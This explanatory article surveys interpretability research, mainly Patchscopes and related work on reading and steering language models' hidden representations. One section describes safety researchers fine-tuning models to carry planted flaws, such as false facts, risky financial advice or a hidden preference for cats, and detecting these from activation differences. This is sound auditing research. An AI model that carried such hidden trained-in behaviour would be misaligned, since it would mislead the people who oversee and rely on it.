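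These were small models, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. But the likely cause is not specific to brackets. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), by Andrew Lampinen and two colleagues, describes a network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. When the researchers kept only its two main directions, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Simplification tends to remove features that matter to a model's behaviour but take up little of its hidden representations. This is a serious problem for safety work, where explanations are often meant to predict what a model will do in untested situations.

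### Using explanations to steer a model

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024), Usha Bhalla and Himabindu Lakkaraju, both at Harvard, worked with Suraj Srinivas and Ghandeharioun to put several popular methods through the same practical test. They reasoned that if a method correctly identifies the concept "coffee" inside a model, then strengthening that concept should make the model write about coffee.

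They compared four methods of reading hidden representations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a text mentions coffee, from a hidden representation. The logit lens applies the model's final step early, converting an intermediate representation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The tuned lens does the same after a learned adjustment, because intermediate representations are not quite in the form the final step requires. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each representation from a few active features out of many thousands. Its features are unnamed, so people or another language model must label them.

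Only the sparse autoencoder came with a way to convert its features back into the model's hidden representation, so the researchers devised one for each lens. For probes, they added the probe's weights to the hidden representation. They could then strengthen a concept, put the altered representation into the model and have it continue the text. They used ten simple topics, including coffee, yoga and San Francisco, 210 open-ended prompts and four models with up to 8 billion parameters.

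The first of their two metrics, intervention success rate, is how often the chosen concept appears in the text. The second, the coherence–intervention tradeoff, tracks how much the writing gets worse as the success rate rises. The second is needed because, if the concept were yoga, a model that just repeated "yoga" would score perfectly on the first. Another language model graded coherence, and its grades agreed well with those of human raters.

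The two lenses did best of the four methods, succeeding about 50% to 60% of the time when the writing stayed close to its normal quality. All four did worse than prompting the model to write about the topic. Prompting also generally worked better on harder targets, such as making the model answer in French. Some interventions made the text repetitive or absurd. One output included a question about whether the reader knew "that the piano is actually a Christian Muslim".

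Every probe detected its topic with 100% accuracy on test sentences, yet the probes were poor at steering. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the probes had often learned something that merely accompanied the topic in the training sentences. The labels for sparse autoencoder features were unreliable. For example, a feature labelled as references to coffee might actually respond to beans.

The test favoured the lenses, since their features are words and success on the simple topics meant producing a word. The researchers deliberately chose this easy case, which makes the weak results more telling. Losing to a prompt is less serious than it sounds, because a prompt reveals nothing about how the model works. More worryingly, the explanations often failed to predict what would happen when someone acted on them. Another team's independently developed benchmark, AxBench, produced similar results.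 Bhalla and colleagues saw more promise in features trained for steering with labelled examples.

Explanations can also be useful in the prompt itself. Lakkaraju and Ghandeharioun had worked on an earlier study, led by Satyapriya Krishna and published at NeurIPS in 2023. The team scored how much each part of an input had influenced a prediction, then turned the scores into written hints for a language model. The hints improved accuracy by about 10% to 25% on a range of tasks.

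### Illusions and opportunities

Hase told Filan that early heatmaps excited researchers because they looked convincing, but that most turned out not to help people in studies. So he now wants researchers to judge a method by whether it helps with a task, such as finding a fault that ordinary testing would miss. In 2024 he thought the field was still building and evaluating its tools and was not yet ready to rely on them to catch safety failures.

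Ghandeharioun presents this kind of checking as part of her work. Her Google Research staff page describes her as demystifying the inner workings of models and "correcting collective misconceptions along the way". Her CV lists two 2024 talks about "illusions" and "opportunities" in interpretability, one at the Oxford Machine Learning Summer School and the other at an ICML workshop. Earlier that year, she and her colleagues had released a new method, Patchscopes.

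## Patchscopes and later work on language models

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to describe a hidden representation in sentences, whereas a probe turns the representation into a label and the logit lens turns it into a ranking of single words. Ghandeharioun and Avi Caciularu were joint first authors. Their coauthors were Adam Pearce and Lucas Dixon of Google and Mor Geva, who worked at both Google and Tel Aviv University. Geva and Caciularu had already built a tool together for inspecting language models. The team presented Patchscopes at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in 2024.

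### How a Patchscope works

Patching means replacing a hidden representation in one run of a model with one taken from another run. Researchers had mostly used it to find out which parts of a model mattered for an answer, as in causal tracing. Ghandeharioun and colleagues instead moved the representation into a new prompt, written so that the model would put it into words. They call each such set-up a Patchscope. It has four steps:

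1. Run a source model *M* on a source prompt *S*, and save the hidden representation *h* of token number *i* at layer ℓ.
2. Apply a function *f* to *h*. Often *f* changes nothing, but it can also convert *h* into a form that suits a different layer or model.
3. Run a target model *M*∗ on a target prompt *T* as far as layer ℓ∗, and replace the representation of token number *i*∗ with *f*(*h*).
4. Let the target model finish the run and continue the text.

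The source is (*S*, *i*, *M*, ℓ) and the target is (*T*, *i*∗, *f*, *M*∗, ℓ∗). The two models can be the same, as they were in most of the experiments. For example, to check whether a country's representation is enough to recover its capital, a researcher can patch that representation over the "X" in "The capital of X is". The target run doesn't include the source prompt, so any information from that prompt must come through *h*.

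Several older methods fit this notation. The logit lens uses the same model as source and target (*M*∗ = *M*), leaves *h* unchanged and patches it into the last layer (ℓ∗ = *L*). No layers remain in which the patched token could mix with the others, so the target prompt has no effect and the model computes softmax(*W*ₑ*h*). Here *W*ₑ is the matrix that converts a representation into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The tuned lens differs only in that *f* is a learned adjustment. In causal tracing, the target prompt is a noisy copy of the source prompt, and ℓ∗ = ℓ.

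Ghandeharioun and colleagues value the notation because it links methods that had seemed unrelated and makes untried combinations easy to spot. They write that it isn't a contribution in itself.

### A name, layer by layer

One new combination traces how a model identifies what a name refers to. The source prompt was "Diana, Princess of Wales", and the team took the representation of its last token from successive early layers of Vicuna 13B, an open chatbot model. The target prompt gave short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, and ended with "x". The team replaced the representation of "x" with each one from the source prompt, at the same layer, and Vicuna generated a description.

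| Layer | Vicuna's description, paraphrased | Part of the name it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom | Wales |
| 3 | A country in Europe | Wales |
| 4 | A title held by reigning queens or queens consort | Princess of Wales |
| 5 | A title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales | Princess of Wales |
| 6 | Diana, the first wife of Prince Charles, with her dates | Diana, Princess of Wales |

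The last token can draw on everything before it, and the descriptions suggest that it does so gradually, starting with the nearest words. For "Will Smith", the first descriptions from Vicuna were of the Smithsonian museums, and those from Pythia, another open model, were of the gunmaker Smith & Wesson.

The team repeated the test with the 200 most popular and 200 least popular subjects in a set of trivia questions. On average, the descriptions grew more similar to Wikipedia's over the first five layers and then slowly less so. The decline may be partly an artefact, because a patch at layer 7 leaves the original "x" in place at the layers below, where later tokens can still attend to it. For "Paris Hilton", Vicuna described the socialite at layers 5 and 6, then wrote "Placeholder for a variable or concept" at layer 7.

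Ghandeharioun and colleagues also patched representations from the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model into the 13-billion-parameter version. This generally produced better descriptions than using the smaller model to describe its own representations. It did not help with Pythia, where the smaller model already produced better descriptions than the larger one.

### The experiments and how the team scored them

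Another experiment measured how early in a model's layers its next word could be predicted. The target prompt repeated random tokens in the pattern "cat → cat", which leads the model to repeat whatever token comes last. The team tested four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. From layer 10 upwards, the Patchscope predicted the model's final output better than the logit lens or the tuned lens did, by as much as 98% in layers 18 to 22. In the first ten layers, it was about as good as the logit lens and slightly worse than the tuned lens. The Patchscope needed no training, whereas the team fitted the tuned lens on 10,000 text samples. But it used more computation, because the patched representation still had to pass through the remaining layers.

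To compare Patchscopes with probes, the team tested whether the representation of a name was enough to recover facts about its subject, such as a country's currency. They used GPT-J and 1,453 examples from 12 tasks. The Patchscope was significantly more accurate than a trained probe on six tasks, significantly less accurate on one, and not significantly different on the other five. On the task of naming a company's chief executive, the Patchscope averaged 47.8% accuracy across layers, while the probe averaged 5.0%.

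That gap reflects a limitation of the probes. A probe can only output labels from its training data, and half the tasks had fewer than 40 examples. Few companies share a chief executive, so the right name would often have been missing from those labels. Avoiding this limitation is an advantage of Patchscopes, but the probe's 5% is poor evidence about what the representation contains.

The scoring also favored the Patchscope. The team patched each representation into every target layer in turn and counted the answer as correct if any resulting text contained it within 20 tokens, while the probe gave only one answer. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues ran six of the same tasks on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Patchscopes averaged 38% accuracy when any target layer could supply the answer, but scored between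 6% and 16% when the researchers patched only from layer 15 into the first layer. Another pair of layers might have done better, but somebody inspecting an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which pair to trust.

The same issue affects the best-known result, on two-step questions. To name "the current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic", a model has to get from Visual Basic to Microsoft and from there to Satya Nadella. Models sometimes get each step right separately but still fail to combine them. The team ran Vicuna on "the company that created Visual Basic" alone, then patched the last token's representation into the end of "The current CEO of". This method answered 50% of the questions correctly, compared with 35.71% when Vicuna was asked to think step by step and 19.57% with plain generation.

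The test used only the 46 of 1,104 candidate questions for which Vicuna could supply both facts, and 33 of those began by identifying the country a food comes from. A question counted as solved if any pair of source and target layers worked, and a 40-layer model has 1,600 pairs. Step-by-step prompting was limited to 20 tokens for its reasoning and answer together, barely enough to write out the first step. Its score is also puzzling because it falls between 34.8%, which would be 16 correct answers out of 46, and 37.0%, which would be 17.

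Ghandeharioun and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and say they weren't trying to compete with step-by-step prompting. They also note that they knew in advance where to split each question. The experiment suggests that Vicuna often had the two facts it needed but failed to combine them.

### Whose knowledge is in the description?

Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the layers after the patch can add information that was not in the representation. In the Diana example, the representation at layer 6 may have only identified her, and later layers could have supplied the dates of her life. If the model being studied also writes the description, those dates are at least stored in that model, but a second model may supply information that the first does not contain.

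In a study presented at ICML in 2026, Li and colleagues tested whether such descriptions reveal more than the prompt does. Their baseline was a model given the original text and the question, with no access to hidden representations. With Llama, the baseline averaged 64% on the six tasks, compared with 38% for Patchscopes. With Ministral, a model of similar size, the figures were 68% and 27%. Success on these tasks is therefore weak evidence of insight into a model, since the prompt alone was enough to answer most of the questions, though this doesn't mean the Patchscopes descriptions are wrong.

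They then created facts that only the inspected model could have learned. They trained it on biographies of invented people, each with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and had a copy without this training describe its representations. When the attributes were invented too, Patchscopes scored zero on all six. This is a harsh test, because the describing model would have had to produce invented answers it had never seen.

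A more informative version used real foods and countries, shuffled so that they no longer matched the stereotypes attached to each name. Patchscopes scored 10% or less on four attributes, 24% on favourite sport and 27% on board game. The researchers suspect that the two higher scores reflect lucky guesses. The descriptions matched the stereotypes better than they matched what the inspected model had learned.

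Li and colleagues also reversed the setup, so that only the describing model had learned facts about the invented people. A faithful description would have contained none of these facts, yet Patchscopes "recovered" between 24% and 50% of them. Some of these were probably guesses as well, since each attribute had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes had one attempt per target layer. But LIT, a rival method that trains the describing model and gets only one attempt, still scored between 12% and 45%.

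Ghandeharioun and colleagues had patched only between models of the same family and left other pairings to future work. When Li and colleagues patched from Llama into Ministral, accuracy never exceeded 14%. They still consider such descriptions promising, but want tests that control for where the knowledge comes from. They thank Ghandeharioun, among others, for helpful conversations.

### Traces of fine-tuning

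Patchscopes has done better at revealing what a model has recently learned. Safety researchers often fine-tune a finished model, training it further on one narrow subject to give it a known flaw, and then test their methods on it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) covers 33 of these models, including some trained on false facts about baking and some on risky financial advice.

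The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's hidden representation from the fine-tuned model's, averaged the differences across samples, and patched the result into a prompt of repeated tokens like the one Ghandeharioun's team had used. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, the most likely next tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". For a model trained on risky financial advice, they included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

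The web text was unrelated to cats or finance, so the objection that a description merely repeats the prompt doesn't apply. The task was also easier than Li's, because the method only had to suggest a general subject, whereas the invented biographies required a specific fact about a particular person.

The team then gave the results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had been trained to do. The agent was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better on specific details. These gains can't be attributed to Patchscopes alone, because the agent also had logit lens results and samples of text written while the researchers added the difference to the model's representations.

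An ordinary model may also be harder to interpret. The researchers suspect that the traces come from overfitting to training data on a single subject, and mixing in unrelated text mostly removed them. They warn that narrowly trained models may be poor stand-ins for models that acquire a flaw during broader training, so their success with Patchscopes is limited evidence that the method would work in a safety audit.

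### Racing Thoughts

Ghandeharioun later used Patchscopes in *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) to study why a model that has just read about John going fishing might mistakenly say he can use an ATM at the bank. Michael Lepori of Brown University led the work and presented it with colleagues at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in April 2025.

Their explanation, which they call the LLM race conditions hypothesis, is that the question mark takes in the meaning of "bank" too early. In computing, a race condition is a bug in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. Here the timing matters because later layers can't send a correction back to earlier ones.

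The researchers tested this on Gemma 2 9B, a 42-layer model from Google. With Patchscopes, they found that the representation of "bank" mixed both meanings in the early layers and favoured the river only in later ones. When processing the question, the model drew on the ambiguous word only in a limited range of layers, which they call the critical window. This window ended near layer 20, and if the meaning became clear after that, it was too late to affect the answer.

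To test the hypothesis causally, they patched representations from later layers into earlier ones, which made the settled meaning available sooner. Accuracy improved by more than 30% when they searched for the best pair of layers for each question. That search requires knowing the right answer, so the figure overstates how well the technique would work as a practical fix. The result is still good evidence for the hypothesis, because the patch used representations the model had computed itself, and moving them earlier was often enough to correct the mistake.

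Newer models make this error much less often. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, give a similar example from Gemini 2.5 Flash, recorded in 2025. The model advised a man with a fishing pole on what to wear at a river bank, then said he would very likely find an ATM there. Mozer and colleagues argue that the limit remains because it comes from the architecture, in which information moves only upwards through the layers. Writing out reasoning gets around the limit, since each written word re-enters the model at the bottom. But they consider this wasteful for something people do without thinking, such as choosing the right sense of "bank". They would rather build models whose deep layers can feed back into shallow ones.

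### Counting, users and current research

Ghandeharioun also worked with Geva, Gilad Yehudai, Haim Kaplan and Amir Globerson on *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024), about whether a model can count how often a token appears in a text. According to the abstract on her Google Research page, a model can do this if the size of its hidden representations grows in proportion to the text's length. The researchers give theoretical reasons why a model of fixed size probably can't count once the text is too long for that size, and their experiments showed the predicted drop in performance. This limit applies to what the model does internally, so a model that writes out its count or runs a program may still get the answer.

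In *Who's Asking?*, presented at NeurIPS in 2024, Ghandeharioun, Lepori, Dixon and three colleagues found that how a model handles harmful requests depends on whom it takes the user to be.

*Racing Thoughts*, from April 2025, is the most recent paper on Ghandeharioun's public list. Her Google Research page lists no newer project and describes her current research only as mostly about interpretability.
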